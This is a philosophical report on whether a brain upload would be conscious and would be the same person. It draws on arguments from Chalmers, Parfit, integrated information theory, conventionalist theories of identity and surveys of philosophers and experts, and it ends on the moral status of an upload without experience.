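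A better objection is that some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be massively wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning and Joe does not. But Mogensen reports that the philosopher Ned Block finds this answer circular. If Joe's experience has faded, then whatever normally keeps people's beliefs about their experience accurate has failed in him. Calling him healthy because his neurons and chips exchange the right signals assumes that only the signals matter, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks this is a real gap in Chalmers's argument, although he would not be surprised if somebody closed it.

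Even a successful argument from fading would show only that the duplicate has some experience. It might still see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers addresses this possibility with another thought experiment, which he calls dancing qualia. If the two ends of the series differ as much as red and blue, somewhere along it two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts must have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in a patient's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would make an apple in front of the patient look blue instead of red, or red again. Yet he would notice nothing, even while paying full attention, because the signals in his brain would be the same in both positions. Chalmers adds that if such unnoticed changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time, since the molecules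 in a living brain never stop changing. He originally considered this the more powerful of his two arguments but, according to Mogensen, now prefers the one about fading.

Mogensen has his own reply to the argument from fading. Suppose the experience of watching the game simply is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, halfway through the replacement of Joe's neurons, there is no definite answer to whether he has his vivid experience of the game, but he definitely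 doesn't have a faded one. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what he experiences.

This solution depends on two contested assumptions. The first is that there are borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to make sense of. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to human beings in small steps, and it would be incredible if one of those steps had suddenly produced experience. The second assumption is that no part of a person's experience can exist except as part of the whole. Otherwise a surgeon could replace only the neurons that handle vision and produce someone who hears and feels as before but has no visual experience and doesn't realise it.

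Mogensen's reply seems to succeed as a defence, because someone who already believes that consciousness is biological can keep that belief without accepting that anyone could be as confused as Joe. But it gives no one else a reason to adopt the belief. Chalmers never claimed to prove that an exact duplicate would have experience, only that denying it means accepting something very implausible, and Mogensen has made the denial easier to accept.

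### Simulated storms and simulated brains

In the story about Joe, each neuron gets its own chip. Ann's upload would be a program on the clinic's computer, in which the "neurons" are numbers in memory that a few processors update in turn. Chalmers thinks this difference does not matter. He imagines tiny people taking over the work of the neurons, then taking over each other's tasks until one person does everything and keeps the state of each neuron on slips of paper. If the pattern of cause and effect among the slips is the same as it was among the neurons, he says, the system as a whole has the experiences, although the person inside does not share them.

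Many people take this as proof that something has gone wrong. In Searle's similar "Chinese room" case, a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible answers without understanding a word. Block asks whether the population of China would have a single mind if its members signalled to one another as neurons do. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion cells should produce experience, and yet they do. That is a fair answer to an appeal to intuition, but it shows only that intuition is a poor guide here.

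Searle is also associated with the objection that a simulation is not the real thing. A simulated storm leaves the computer dry and a simulated stomach digests nothing, so there seems to be no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. Chalmers replies that simulations lose some properties and keep others. They lose wetness because it depends on what a thing is made of, but a simulated computer really is a computer because being one depends only on how a thing is organised. If experience also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation will have it. Chalmers supports that premise with the argument from gradual replacement, so his reply is only as strong as that argument.

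In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) give a more cautious reply. They distinguish a machine that merely represents a brain from one that has the brain's organisation. In the first, the states match the brain's only because an observer has decided that certain numbers stand for certain voltages. In the second, the states are real divisions in the hardware's own behaviour, so disturbing one changes the others as it would in the brain. If experience depends on this kind of organisation, any machine that has it is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma don't claim that every brain simulation would qualify, or that any present computer does. They conclude only that anyone who denies experience to a simulation must say what it lacks.

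Biological theorists can try to meet that demand. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares brains with chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that turn light into sugar. It grants that if experience depends on particular molecules, a digital brain will lack experience for the same reason that a simulated chloroplast makes no sugar. But nobody has yet identified such molecules or explained why the molecules themselves should matter, rather than their effects on the rest of the brain.

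### Does the hardware matter?

According to integrated information theory, uploads on ordinary computers would lack the physical integration that experience requires. The theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties experience to how the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this influence would be lost if the system were divided into separate pieces. A brain scores high because its neurons form dense feedback loops. In an ordinary computer, each transistor depends on very few others, so the theory treats the machine as many tiny systems rather than one large one. Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

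Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of very small systems in which one, a simple computer, perfectly simulated the other. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one pair in detail. According to the theory, a system of four logic gates forms a single whole, while the 117-gate computer needed to simulate it has zero integrated information when taken as a whole.

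The theory assigns experience to any suitable system, however small, so fragments of such a computer might have some. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, notes that Chalmers has asked the theory's supporters about this. *Only what exists can cause* answers that some fragments do score above zero, but their structure is trivial and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. If that is right, Ann's upload would have only scattered, minimal experiences, none of them related to Ann.

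The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious in the way people are if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. So on this theory, Ann needs to ask what kind of machine the clinic will use. A perfect scan run on an ordinary server would give her nothing, but the same scan built into brain-like hardware might give her everything she wants, provided the upload would also be her.

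Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses a thought experiment about gradual replacement to argue against Tononi's integrated information theory. Tiny machines secretly transfer the work of Tononi's neurons and their connections to an outside computer. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still lectures about integrated information and insists that he is conscious. If someone then shows him a scan of his dormant brain, he could disbelieve the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory, because the real Tononi holds that his own consciousness is the one thing he cannot doubt, and his twin reasons the same way.

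Shanahan then supposes that the doctors torture Twin Tononi and afterwards switch the biological brain back on, with its connections updated to match. According to the theory, nobody felt any pain, but Tononi will remember agony. The doctors then offer him $10,000 to repeat the procedure, and promise to erase the memory before they switch his neurons back on. If he believes his theory, he should accept, because he will neither feel nor remember any pain. Shanahan doubts that even the theory's poorest and most dedicated supporter would do so.

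That is probably true, but it is little evidence about whether the theory is correct. Someone who was 95% sure that the torture would be painless would still have good reason to refuse, because avoiding a one-in-twenty chance of real torture is worth more than $10,000. Shanahan makes a stronger point about self-knowledge. When people say they are conscious, they have not measured the Φ of their own brains, and a high Φ plays no part in causing them to say it. So if the theory is correct, Tononi has no better grounds than his twin for claiming to be conscious, even though the theory starts from the certainty of that claim. Its supporters can answer that he is certain because he has the experience and not because of what he says, but his twin would give the same answer.

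The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a different reason for doubt. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he argues that perfect copying of a brain could remain impossible even a million years from now only if the brain magnifies tiny quantum events that nobody can measure without disturbing, and whose origins go back to the early universe. Otherwise someone could copy those events or predict them by observing their origins. He has also speculated that experience itself may need a substrate that nobody can copy. He admits that the physical picture sounds like "a tall order". If it were true, Ann could have only an approximate upload. It might still talk like her and remember her life, but arguments about exact duplicates would not apply to it.

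### Asking the upload

Asking an upload whether it is conscious won't settle the question, because an exact upload will say yes whether it is or not. Its words come from the same chain of causes that would have produced Ann's, so if that chain can run without experience, the upload will still say the same thing. Illusionists, who think that experience as philosophers describe it only seems to exist, will add that there is nothing further to find out, but everyone else has to look for other evidence.

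A negative answer would be more informative than a positive one. If the upload complained that music now sounded flat or that half its field of vision was missing, the engineers would know they had copied something badly. A positive answer would show that the copy was behaving correctly, which the clinic could also learn by checking whether it remembered Ann's telephone number.

Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives with partly artificial brains are behaving normally, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that they would be conscious, because they would behave the same way even if they were not.

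The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a chip test, which resembles a gradual upload that stops early. Surgeons temporarily disable a small brain area that supports experience and have a chip take over its function. The patient then reports whether anything is missing. If something is missing and no improved chip restores it, chips may be the wrong material for consciousness. A report that nothing is missing is a reason to think chips can support it. An advantage of the test is that the patient is still mostly biological, so hardly anyone would doubt that she is conscious.

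Chalmers saw the problem decades ago when he considered trying out his dancing qualia switch. He wrote that there would be little point, because everyone knows the patient will report no change. If the chip sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the speech areas receive what they always received, and the patient says what she would always have said. She can report a loss only if the chip fails to do the neurons' job, and then the cause may be the chip's design rather than silicon itself. Chalmers still thought a report of no change would be hard to dispute, since he finds it incredible that an attentive person could miss so large a change. So the test will show that the chip works, but it will reassure only those who share his premise.

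Schneider has also proposed questioning an artificial system that has never encountered human talk of consciousness, to see whether it comes up on its own with ideas such as life after death. An upload could not take this test fairly. Ann's upload, for example, would remember her 70 years of hearing and talking about experience.

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose a strategy for preventing suffering in digital minds, called Access, Monitor, Prevent. For access, developers would create an advanced digital system only if a series of small changes could in principle turn it into a normally functioning human being. Each change would have to preserve the system's organisation and replace at most a tenth of it. Saad and Bradley use the dancing qualia argument to conclude that the system's experiences cannot be very different from that human being's. Developers would then monitor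 the system for the internal states that go with suffering in humans, and prevent it from entering them, for example by shielding it from whatever would cause them.

Most artificial systems would fail the first requirement because they are organised so differently from a brain, but brain emulations fit it unusually well. Saad and Bradley conclude only that *if* the system is conscious, its experiences resemble the human's. That is enough for their purpose of avoiding pain in uploads, because a system with no experience cannot suffer. But Ann needs to know whether there will be any experience at all, because for her a non-conscious upload would be the worst mistake the clinic could make.

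### Cheaper uploads

Suppose the first uploads are conscious. They will also be expensive to run, so whoever pays for the computers will look for savings. Engineers could merge neurons that usually fire together, or replace a whole region with a smaller program that turns the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. They would keep the changes that made no visible difference to the upload's behaviour. After some years, the upload might run at a thousandth of the original cost and still behave like Ann.

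The argument from gradual replacement gives no reason to think this upload has experiences. Chalmers applies it only to duplicates that keep the brain's organisation in detail, and the engineers have been removing that organisation, gradually turning an emulation into what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation.

People who disagree about digital minds agree on this point. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's functional states purely by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. By that definition, a brain is equivalent to a gigantic lookup table that lists a response for every situation. They now consider the definition incomplete for this reason, and want to include what happens inside the system when someone disturbs its parts. Integrated information theory makes an even sharper distinction between systems that behave the same way. As Shanahan explains, Tononi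 and Koch describe a small network with feedback and a larger one without it that does the same thing. The network with feedback has a Φ above zero, and the other has a Φ of zero. An engineer who removed the feedback loops to simplify the program would see no change in its behaviour.

Such savings could not extend to a lookup table for a whole person. Even a brain region that received only 100 on-or-off signals would need 2<sup>100</sup> entries, more than a million trillion trillion, to cover a single moment. Practical shortcuts are therefore approximations, which will sometimes cause noticeable errors, such as a slip of memory or a strange reaction. These errors limit the danger only if someone looks for them and treats them as a warning. An operator who wants cheap labour may not care, and may even prefer a worker who is no longer distracted by a headache or a sunset. Nothing guarantees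 that experience earns an operator more than it costs to run, and this gives Bostrom's picture of a rich society without experience much of its force.

A law could require operators to keep the original scan and to make no change that alters an upload's internal organisation. But legislators would have to say how much detail counts, and nobody knows. Protecting every molecular detail would make uploads unaffordable, but protecting only the firing of neurons might allow a change that ends experience. Even if Ann is right about the machine the clinic shows her, she could lose all experience in an update ten years later.

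### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems that have subjective experience. The group included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Everyone gave probabilities and explained their reasoning in writing.

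The median participant put the probability that such systems are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median probability that the first would exist by 2030 was 20%, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first system with that capacity to be an AI built by machine learning. Most also doubted that a computer without experience could have any welfare, which is close to the first premise of the argument from experience.

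A median of 90% means that half the participants gave a probability of 90% or more. It does not mean that nine in ten experts believe in digital minds, or that anyone has measured a 90% chance. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and networks that already take the subject seriously, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050. But nobody in either group had evidence about experience in machines that other people lack. If many of them were persuaded by the same thought experiment about neurons and chips, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the thought experiment itself.

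The survey question was also much easier than Ann's. A digital mind is possible in principle if any computer, however exotic, could have experiences of any kind. Ann needs to know whether a particular program, running on the clinic's hardware with whatever shortcuts the engineers have taken, would have experiences and whether they would be hers. The 90% figure doesn't measure the chance of that, so it would be the wrong number to print on the clinic's consent form.

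## Can people decide for themselves what counts as surviving?

From here on, this report assumes that the upload will be conscious. Ann then knows that someone will wake up in the clinic's computer with her memories, but not whether that person will be her. Some philosophers think the answer depends partly on Ann, because what people can survive depends on what they care about. This view goes well beyond the self-determination that Mill and Sandberg defended, which covers what happens to Ann's body, because it gives her some authority over whether uploading kills her.

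### The teletransporter

Much of the modern debate starts from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. He presses a button on Earth, and a scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. The scanner sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body out of new matter. The man who steps out remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. This is a destructive upload, except that the copy is made of flesh.

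In the branching version, a newer scanner records Parfit's body without destroying it, so he can talk to his copy on Mars over an intercom. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The copy promises to look after Parfit's family and finish his book. Many people who would have used the old machine feel that the man on Earth will not survive through his copy. Yet the copy is the same in both versions, and the main difference is that the original lives a few days longer.

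People who would use the old machine usually hold the pattern view, that a person survives wherever their memories, character and mental organisation continue. People who would refuse usually hold the continuity view, that a person survives only if the same brain or the same unbroken stream of experience continues. Parfit thinks both sides attach too much importance to whether the man on Mars is *him*. He argues from a case in which one person becomes two:

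1. Surgeons transplant each half of Parfit's brain into a new body, and each half is enough to sustain his memories and character. Two people wake up.
2. They are different people, since one could die while the other lived, so Parfit can't be both of them.
3. Nothing makes him one rather than the other, so he is neither. Strictly speaking, he has not survived.
4. If only one of the transplants had worked, he would have survived.
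5. His relation to each of the two people is just as good as it would have been to that single survivor, and a double success can hardly be a failure.
6. So a person can have everything that matters in survival without being the same person as anyone who exists afterwards.

Some philosophers dispute the third step. David Lewis, for instance, argued that two people were there all along and shared a body until the operation. If Parfit is right, however, what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person's earlier and later life. He also denies that anything beyond the facts about the bodies, brains and experiences, such as a soul, could make the man on Mars Parfit or not Parfit. He concludes that teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival, although ordinary survival then amounts to less than most people think.

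Parfit's argument doesn't depend on what Ann wants. If he is right, she has as much reason to care about her upload as about herself tomorrow, even if the idea repels her.

### Survival by convention

If no further fact settles who survives, perhaps people's own concerns and practices do. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend a view of this kind in *Conativism about Personal Identity*. Philosophers call states such as desires and choices "conative", in contrast to beliefs. Ann today is related to various future beings in many ways, whether she likes it or not. One being will have her brain, and another will share her memories. On the version they favour, whichever relation Ann's self-interested concern follows is the one that makes someone in the future the same person as her.

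They illustrate this with Martha and Phyllida, who agree about everything the teletransporter does and that there are no souls. Martha looks forward to life on Mars as her own. Phyllida, who cares about her body, regards the machine as death. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to say what either woman would be mistaken about, though most people would assume that one of them is. They conclude that both could be right, so that the same machine would carry Martha to Mars and kill Phyllida. They disagree with Parfit, who thinks that being the same person need not coincide with what people care about. In their view, an account of what makes someone the same person has failed if it allows the two to differ.

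In an earlier paper, *How to be a Conventional Person*, the two philosophers compare persons with nations. A nation consists of a territory, a population and certain conventions, and without the conventions only land and people would remain. A person likewise consists of a conscious being together with practices such as anticipating one's future, making plans and taking responsibility for one's past. Nobody notices these practices in ordinary life because everyone agrees that a person with the same body and mind has survived. People notice them only in cases like Ann's, where body and mind are separated and no convention is settled.

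In *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, the philosopher Trenton Merricks asks who really fears "death by paradigm shift". If persons depended on conventions, a big enough change in how people think could end someone's existence without physically harming her. *How to be a Conventional Person* accepts this consequence but makes it less alarming. A decree that brown-haired people were no longer persons would not end anyone's existence, because brown-haired people would go on making plans and caring about their futures. They would stop being persons only if they lost all such attitudes, and even then they would still be conscious human beings. Merricks also suspects that the view is circular, since it seems that persons must exist before conventions can. Conventionalists can answer that a conscious being is able to have these attitudes, and that a person is a conscious being organised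 by them.

Mark Johnston's *Surviving Death* (2010) takes this idea furthest, arguing that people's deepest dispositions to care about the future help determine what they can survive. Johnston imagines three communities. The Hibernators sleep through the winter and regard whoever wakes in the spring as somebody new. The Teletransporters treat teletransportation as a means of travel, while the Human Beings would regard it as death. He thinks each community can be right about its own members. He also concludes that people who came to care about everyone's interests as much as their own would survive the death of their bodies, because they would live on in the rest of humankind.

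Few readers will believe that a saint literally survives because strangers are still alive. The saint surely doesn't expect to have the strangers' experiences. A conventionalist who wants to say that Martha survives but the saint doesn't can say that the right kind of concern is anticipation rather than goodwill. Ann may worry about her daughter's operation without expecting to feel it herself. But the view then depends on what a person expects to experience, and critics attack it on that point.

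None of these philosophers thinks that Ann could make herself survive by signing a form. The relevant attitudes are dispositions formed over a lifetime, and she can no more drop them overnight than she can decide to stop loving someone. But they can change slowly. This view therefore has the uncomfortable implication that the clinic's advertising could make a lethal procedure survivable, with no change to the equipment, by gradually leading patients to think of their uploads as themselves.

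Conventionalists also disagree about whose attitudes count. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time*, a survey of these theories, distinguishes private versions, in which survival depends on the individual's attitudes, from public ones, in which it depends on a community's practices. Self-determination in the strong sense requires a private version. On a public one, Ann would survive only if other people treated uploads as the people they were made from, and she would have no more say than anyone else. But a private version would be hard to write into law. On that version, the clinic would have killed Phyllida but only moved Martha, and a court could tell the two cases apart only by examining what each woman had been disposed to care about.

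### Wanting to be the copy

The main objection to the strong claim is that wanting to be the copy doesn't give anyone the copy's experiences. Commenters on the web forum LessWrong raise it repeatedly in response to *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a post by a user called Usul. Usul holds the continuity view and identifies a person with a bare awareness that is separate from memory and character. In one of the post's examples, a man has his brain scanned as a backup before rafting on lava, then dies in an accident. Usul asks whether the man on the raft would experience anything differently because the backup existed. Knowing that someone would look after his family might comfort him, but so would life insurance.

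Another participant puts the objection more directly, arguing that nobody can start seeing what Barack Obama sees by deciding to identify with him. Likewise, however much someone entering a teletransporter wants to identify with the copy on Mars, that wish doesn't affect whether they will experience stepping out there.

Suppose a clinic scans Ann without harming her, creates an upload from the scan, and tells her that tomorrow the woman in the bed will have a painful procedure while the upload listens to a concert. Ann could decide tonight to identify only with the upload, but the woman in the bed would still feel the pain and would remember making that decision.

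A participant called torekp answers that "I will wake up there" and "someone else will, and will think he's me" are "just different descriptions" of the same events. Both sides agree about where every molecule will be, that a person at the destination will have certain experiences, and that no one will be left at the sending end. When told to take the inside view, torekp replies that it doesn't help. People remember their past lives, but their memories don't show whether their brain or their pattern makes them the same person, and the person who wakes up won't be able to tell either. A traveller who looked forward to a happy life on Mars will have been right that someone would enjoy it. For torekp, the only remaining question is whether to call this looking forward selfish or empathetic.

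The Obama comparison is not quite fair to conventionalists. Obama has neither the objector's brain nor their memories, and *How to be a Conventional Person* treats it as settled that nobody survives as someone who has neither. On this view, a person's attitudes matter only when there is a serious candidate for being that person. So the objection defeats the idea that a wish alone is enough for survival, which conventionalists never held.

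It also raises a problem that they can't put aside so easily. People normally care about next week's toothache because they expect to feel it. Conventionalists say instead that the toothache will be a person's own partly because she cares about it in the right way. But a woman so depressed that she no longer cares what happens to her will feel just as much pain next week as anyone else. The two philosophers could reply that a conscious being will be in pain but that she is no longer a person, which is what they say of human beings who lose all concern for their future. It seems much more natural to say that the pain will be hers.

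### Is the disagreement only about words?

If the two descriptions state the same facts, Ann's question about whether she will wake up is like asking whether a club that closes and reopens with the same members is the same club. Someone could know the club's whole history and still not have an answer, because all that remains is to decide how to use the words "same club". But anyone who treats Ann's question this way has already assumed a lot, including that there is no further fact about whether she will wake up.

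The pattern side has to assume that a complete description of all the bodies, brains, memories and experiences leaves nothing out. Ann may feel that it leaves out which of those experiences she should expect. One of the forum's more sympathetic explainers of the pattern view admits to a similar feeling. That participant expects to get up from the scanning couch after a non-destructive upload, although the theory seems to require giving each outcome a 50% chance. This shows how hard it is to anticipate the future in that way, though it is a report of a habit and not an argument.

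The continuity side has to assume that something besides memory and resemblance ties a person's present experience to one particular future experience. If that link is an unbroken stream of experience, dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia are a problem, since both seem to interrupt it. Usul prefers to tie awareness to matter, because the same matter can't be in two places at once. But Usul also accepts that the brain replaces many of its atoms over a lifetime, and isn't worried by this because the electrical and chemical processes continue undisturbed. The process then seems to matter more than the atoms, and anyone who accepts this needs to explain why the process couldn't continue in silicon.

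Another participant tests Usul's view by posing as a galactic overlord who has disintegrated every person each night and replaced them with a copy by morning. The overlord offers to leave Usul alone for a month and then destroy Usul for good. Anyone who holds the pattern view should refuse, since the nightly replacement does them no harm and they would lose decades of life by accepting. Usul would probably accept, because a month of one's own life is better than a day. That choice is consistent with Usul's view, but the view implies that billions of people could have died every night without anyone noticing, including the copies who woke up the next day.

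The two sides would therefore make different choices, which people who disagree only about a word have no reason to do. They may disagree about a fact, or they may agree about the facts and care about different things, as Martha and Phyllida do. To tell which, we would need to know whether there is a further fact about who will have which experience. Calling the dispute verbal does not settle it, because that assumes the pattern side is right that there is no such fact.

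Kovacs defends a more modest form of conventionalism in *Diachronic Self-making*. In his view, how long each thing lasts does not depend on convention or on what anyone thinks, and people's thoughts about themselves settle only which thing they refer to when they say "I". There might be one thing that ends with Ann's brain and a longer-lasting one that has the upload as its later part. Ann might then make the sentence "I will survive" true by changing how she thinks of herself. But she would not have changed what anybody will feel, and if she fears that her experience will stop, a new meaning for "I" is unlikely to comfort her.

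### Replacing the brain slowly

Many people who distrust scan-and-copy, in which engineers scan the brain and build a new one from the data, feel better about gradual replacement. Usul is inclined to think that a slow transfer would preserve the same consciousness, and Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest method. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends the middle position that people could survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy.

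He is replying to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argued in 2016 that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must succeed or fail together. They imagine an intermediate case where artificial neurons replace all of a brain's neurons in an instant. Scan-and-copy differs from this mainly in where the new brain ends up, which could be light years away instead of a few thousandths of a millimetre from the old neurons. It would be arbitrary if people survived a move of 93 centimetres but not one of 94. Gradual replacement differs from instant replacement only in speed. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a whole brain would take about 1,000 days. Engineers could go slightly faster each time, and there seems to be no particular speed at which patients would start to die.

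Weber answers that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A tree that sheds its leaves and grows new ones is still the same tree, but if something replaced all its cells at once, the result would be a new tree. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later states. If someone gathered the dust of a crumbled Michelangelo statue and put every grain back, the result would be a replica, because its shape would not come from the old statue by immanent causation. An artificial neuron added to a working brain starts as a foreign part, but after working alongside the others for a while, it becomes part of the brain that produces the next state.

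He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, then after ten units 97 of the parts that cause the object's next state are old. The number is 85 at five replacements per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all the parts are replaced at once. By the same arithmetic, at 34 replacements per unit the last original part would be gone before the first replacement counted as old.

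The example shows that gradual and instant replacement can differ in more than speed, which is enough to answer Wiley and Koene. But the three units are an assumption. No one knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become part of a brain, or why it should take any time at all if it works perfectly from the start. Weber also accepts that between slow and instant replacement there must be either an exact speed at which the patient dies or a range of speeds with no definite answer. He points out that the same is true of trees, though he grants that it is harder to accept about oneself.

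His conclusion also requires that a person survive only if the same mental hardware continues. Parfit distinguished a narrow psychological view, on which the same brain must carry a person's memories and character forward, from a wide one, on which any cause will do. Weber believes the narrow view is the closest philosophers have to a standard view. A scan kills Ann if the narrow view is right, but preserves her as well as gradual replacement would if the wide view is right. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, doubts that copying someone's mental states could move that person into a computer, whatever people turn out to be. A defender of the wide view can reply that nothing needs to move, just as a novel can survive the loss of its manuscript if there is a printed copy.

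A variation on gradual replacement makes the narrow view harder to apply. Suppose the surgeon keeps every neuron she removes and reassembles them in their original arrangement in another body. Thomas Hobbes described a similar case, in which someone saves a ship's old planks and puts them back together. By Weber's standard, the woman with the artificial neurons is Ann, and the woman with all of Ann's original neurons is a replica like the rebuilt statue. Usul is troubled by a related case, in which a slow transfer leaves the old brain running alongside the new one, so that two beings seem to meet the definition of Usul.

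If Ann had the choice, gradual replacement would still be safer, because people who hold the pattern view can accept either procedure, while those who hold the continuity view might accept gradual replacement but would have to reject the scan. Unfortunately, 1,000 days is longer than she has. To finish within six months, the machines would have to replace nearly 5,500 neurons a second, and if Weber is right that speed can matter, going that fast might remove the safety advantage.

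### What philosophers and practitioners believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who work in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. One of the main questions was about a teletransporter that uses new matter. They also asked a random sixth of the participants whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death, and others could choose to answer this question.

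For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025 and received 22 responses. They asked whether an optimal whole brain emulation would count as revival and allow continuity of experience.

| Procedure | Who answered | Survival | Death | Other or unsure |
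|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | About 1,575 philosophers | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Digital emulation | About 1,015 philosophers | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Digital emulation | 22 practitioners | 73% | 23% | 5% |

The figures for survival and death include everyone who at least leaned towards that answer. Among the practitioners, 13 mostly or fully expected revival and three leaned towards expecting it. Four mostly or fully expected the opposite, one leaned towards the opposite, and one was unsure.

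Philosophers were more pessimistic about emulation than about the teletransporter, perhaps because some doubt that an emulation would be conscious. The teletransporter question is therefore a better guide to their views on identity alone, and they are almost evenly divided on it. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter. A psychological view of personal identity was the most popular, at 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for a biological view and 14.9% for the view that identity is a further fact. The psychological view had more support than survival did in either thought experiment. The narrow view, that psychological continuity matters but requires the same brain, may explain part of the gap.

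The practitioners' optimism is weak evidence. There were very few of them, many have staked their careers on the hope of revival, and the researchers recruited them through a conference and personal networks. Participants who would not want biostasis themselves were told to answer as they imagined someone who had signed up for it would, so some responses may be guesses about other people's opinions. Even in this group, nearly a quarter doubted that emulation would count as revival.

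One practitioner commented that "Identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of someone who had been enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic about having survived, while an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was. Martha's upload would send home cheerful messages about her journey, and Phyllida's might mourn Phyllida. The comment fits conventionalism well, since the concerns that are supposed to determine survival would be copied along with everything else. But the uploads would send the same messages if the continuity view were true, so the messages are no better evidence that anyone survived than they are that the uploads are conscious.

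### What Ann can decide

Ann can decide what she wants the upload for. She may care most about what it could do for her family or her unfinished work, whether or not it is her, and nobody is better placed to judge how much that matters to her. She may also conclude that her memories and character are what she has valued in her own life, and come to look forward to the upload's life much as she looks forward to next year. Parfit found that his own death seemed less bad to him once he stopped believing in a further fact, and it would not be irrational for Ann to follow him.

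She may not be able to decide whether she will experience anything after the scan, because her preference can't determine which theory of survival is true. If Parfit is right, there is no deeper fact for her to be wrong about, and her concern for the upload is as well founded as her concern for herself tomorrow. If the continuity view is right, her experience ends on the operating table, however she feels about the upload.

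She can test whether her decision depends on surviving by imagining that the clinic tells her, truthfully, that the upload will be conscious and happy but that she herself will experience nothing more. If she would still sign, her reasons don't depend on surviving, and she doesn't need to settle whether she would. If she would refuse, she is counting on surviving, which she can't bring about by deciding that the upload counts as her.

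## Would an upload without experience still have a right to choose?

Suppose the upload has no subjective experience. It still remembers Ann's life, shares her opinions, and is working on the family history she left half finished. The clinic proposes to delete the upload so that another patient can use the computer. The upload objects, giving the reasons Ann would have given. Does the clinic owe it anything for its own sake?

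Philosophers disagree about whether an upload without experience is possible, and nobody could verify that it felt nothing. But the case is useful because it separates choosing from having experiences. Every adult whose choices the law respects does both, so it is hard to tell whether people respect the choosing itself or only the choices of someone who can feel.

Mill's defence of personal liberty doesn't settle whether the upload has a right to choose, because it relies partly on each person knowing her own feelings best, and the upload has no feelings. Perhaps nothing is good or bad for it either. Yet people often respect a choice that they are sure will leave the chooser worse off, because it is hers to make. If that respect requires only that the chooser have values and plans, Ann's upload qualifies for it.

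### Is a person her experience or her values?

Pumo defends this conclusion in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, the second half of an essay that Chase Carter introduced and edited for the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. Pumo and Carter call an intelligent being without experience a "blindmind". They argue that agency, roughly the ability to track possible futures and choose among them, is what makes a being a moral patient.

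To show that wanting doesn't require feeling, they describe a rock that dodges a man's blows, anticipates his movements and hunts him down. Even if the rock felt nothing, he would hardly deny that it wanted to kill him. This seems right about the word "want", and it makes sense to say that Ann's upload wants to finish the family history. But the man has no reason to help the rock get what it wants, so a moral claim needs more than wanting.

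Their main argument compares two hypothetical procedures on Ann. The first removes only her experience. The result would still pursue her values, and would presumably want its experience back. The second removes her memories, values and character but leaves experience. The result would be an empty observer, which might have some value but would not be Ann. Given new memories and values, that observer would become someone else. They conclude that the agent is the moral patient, and that experience is something an agent can have and use.

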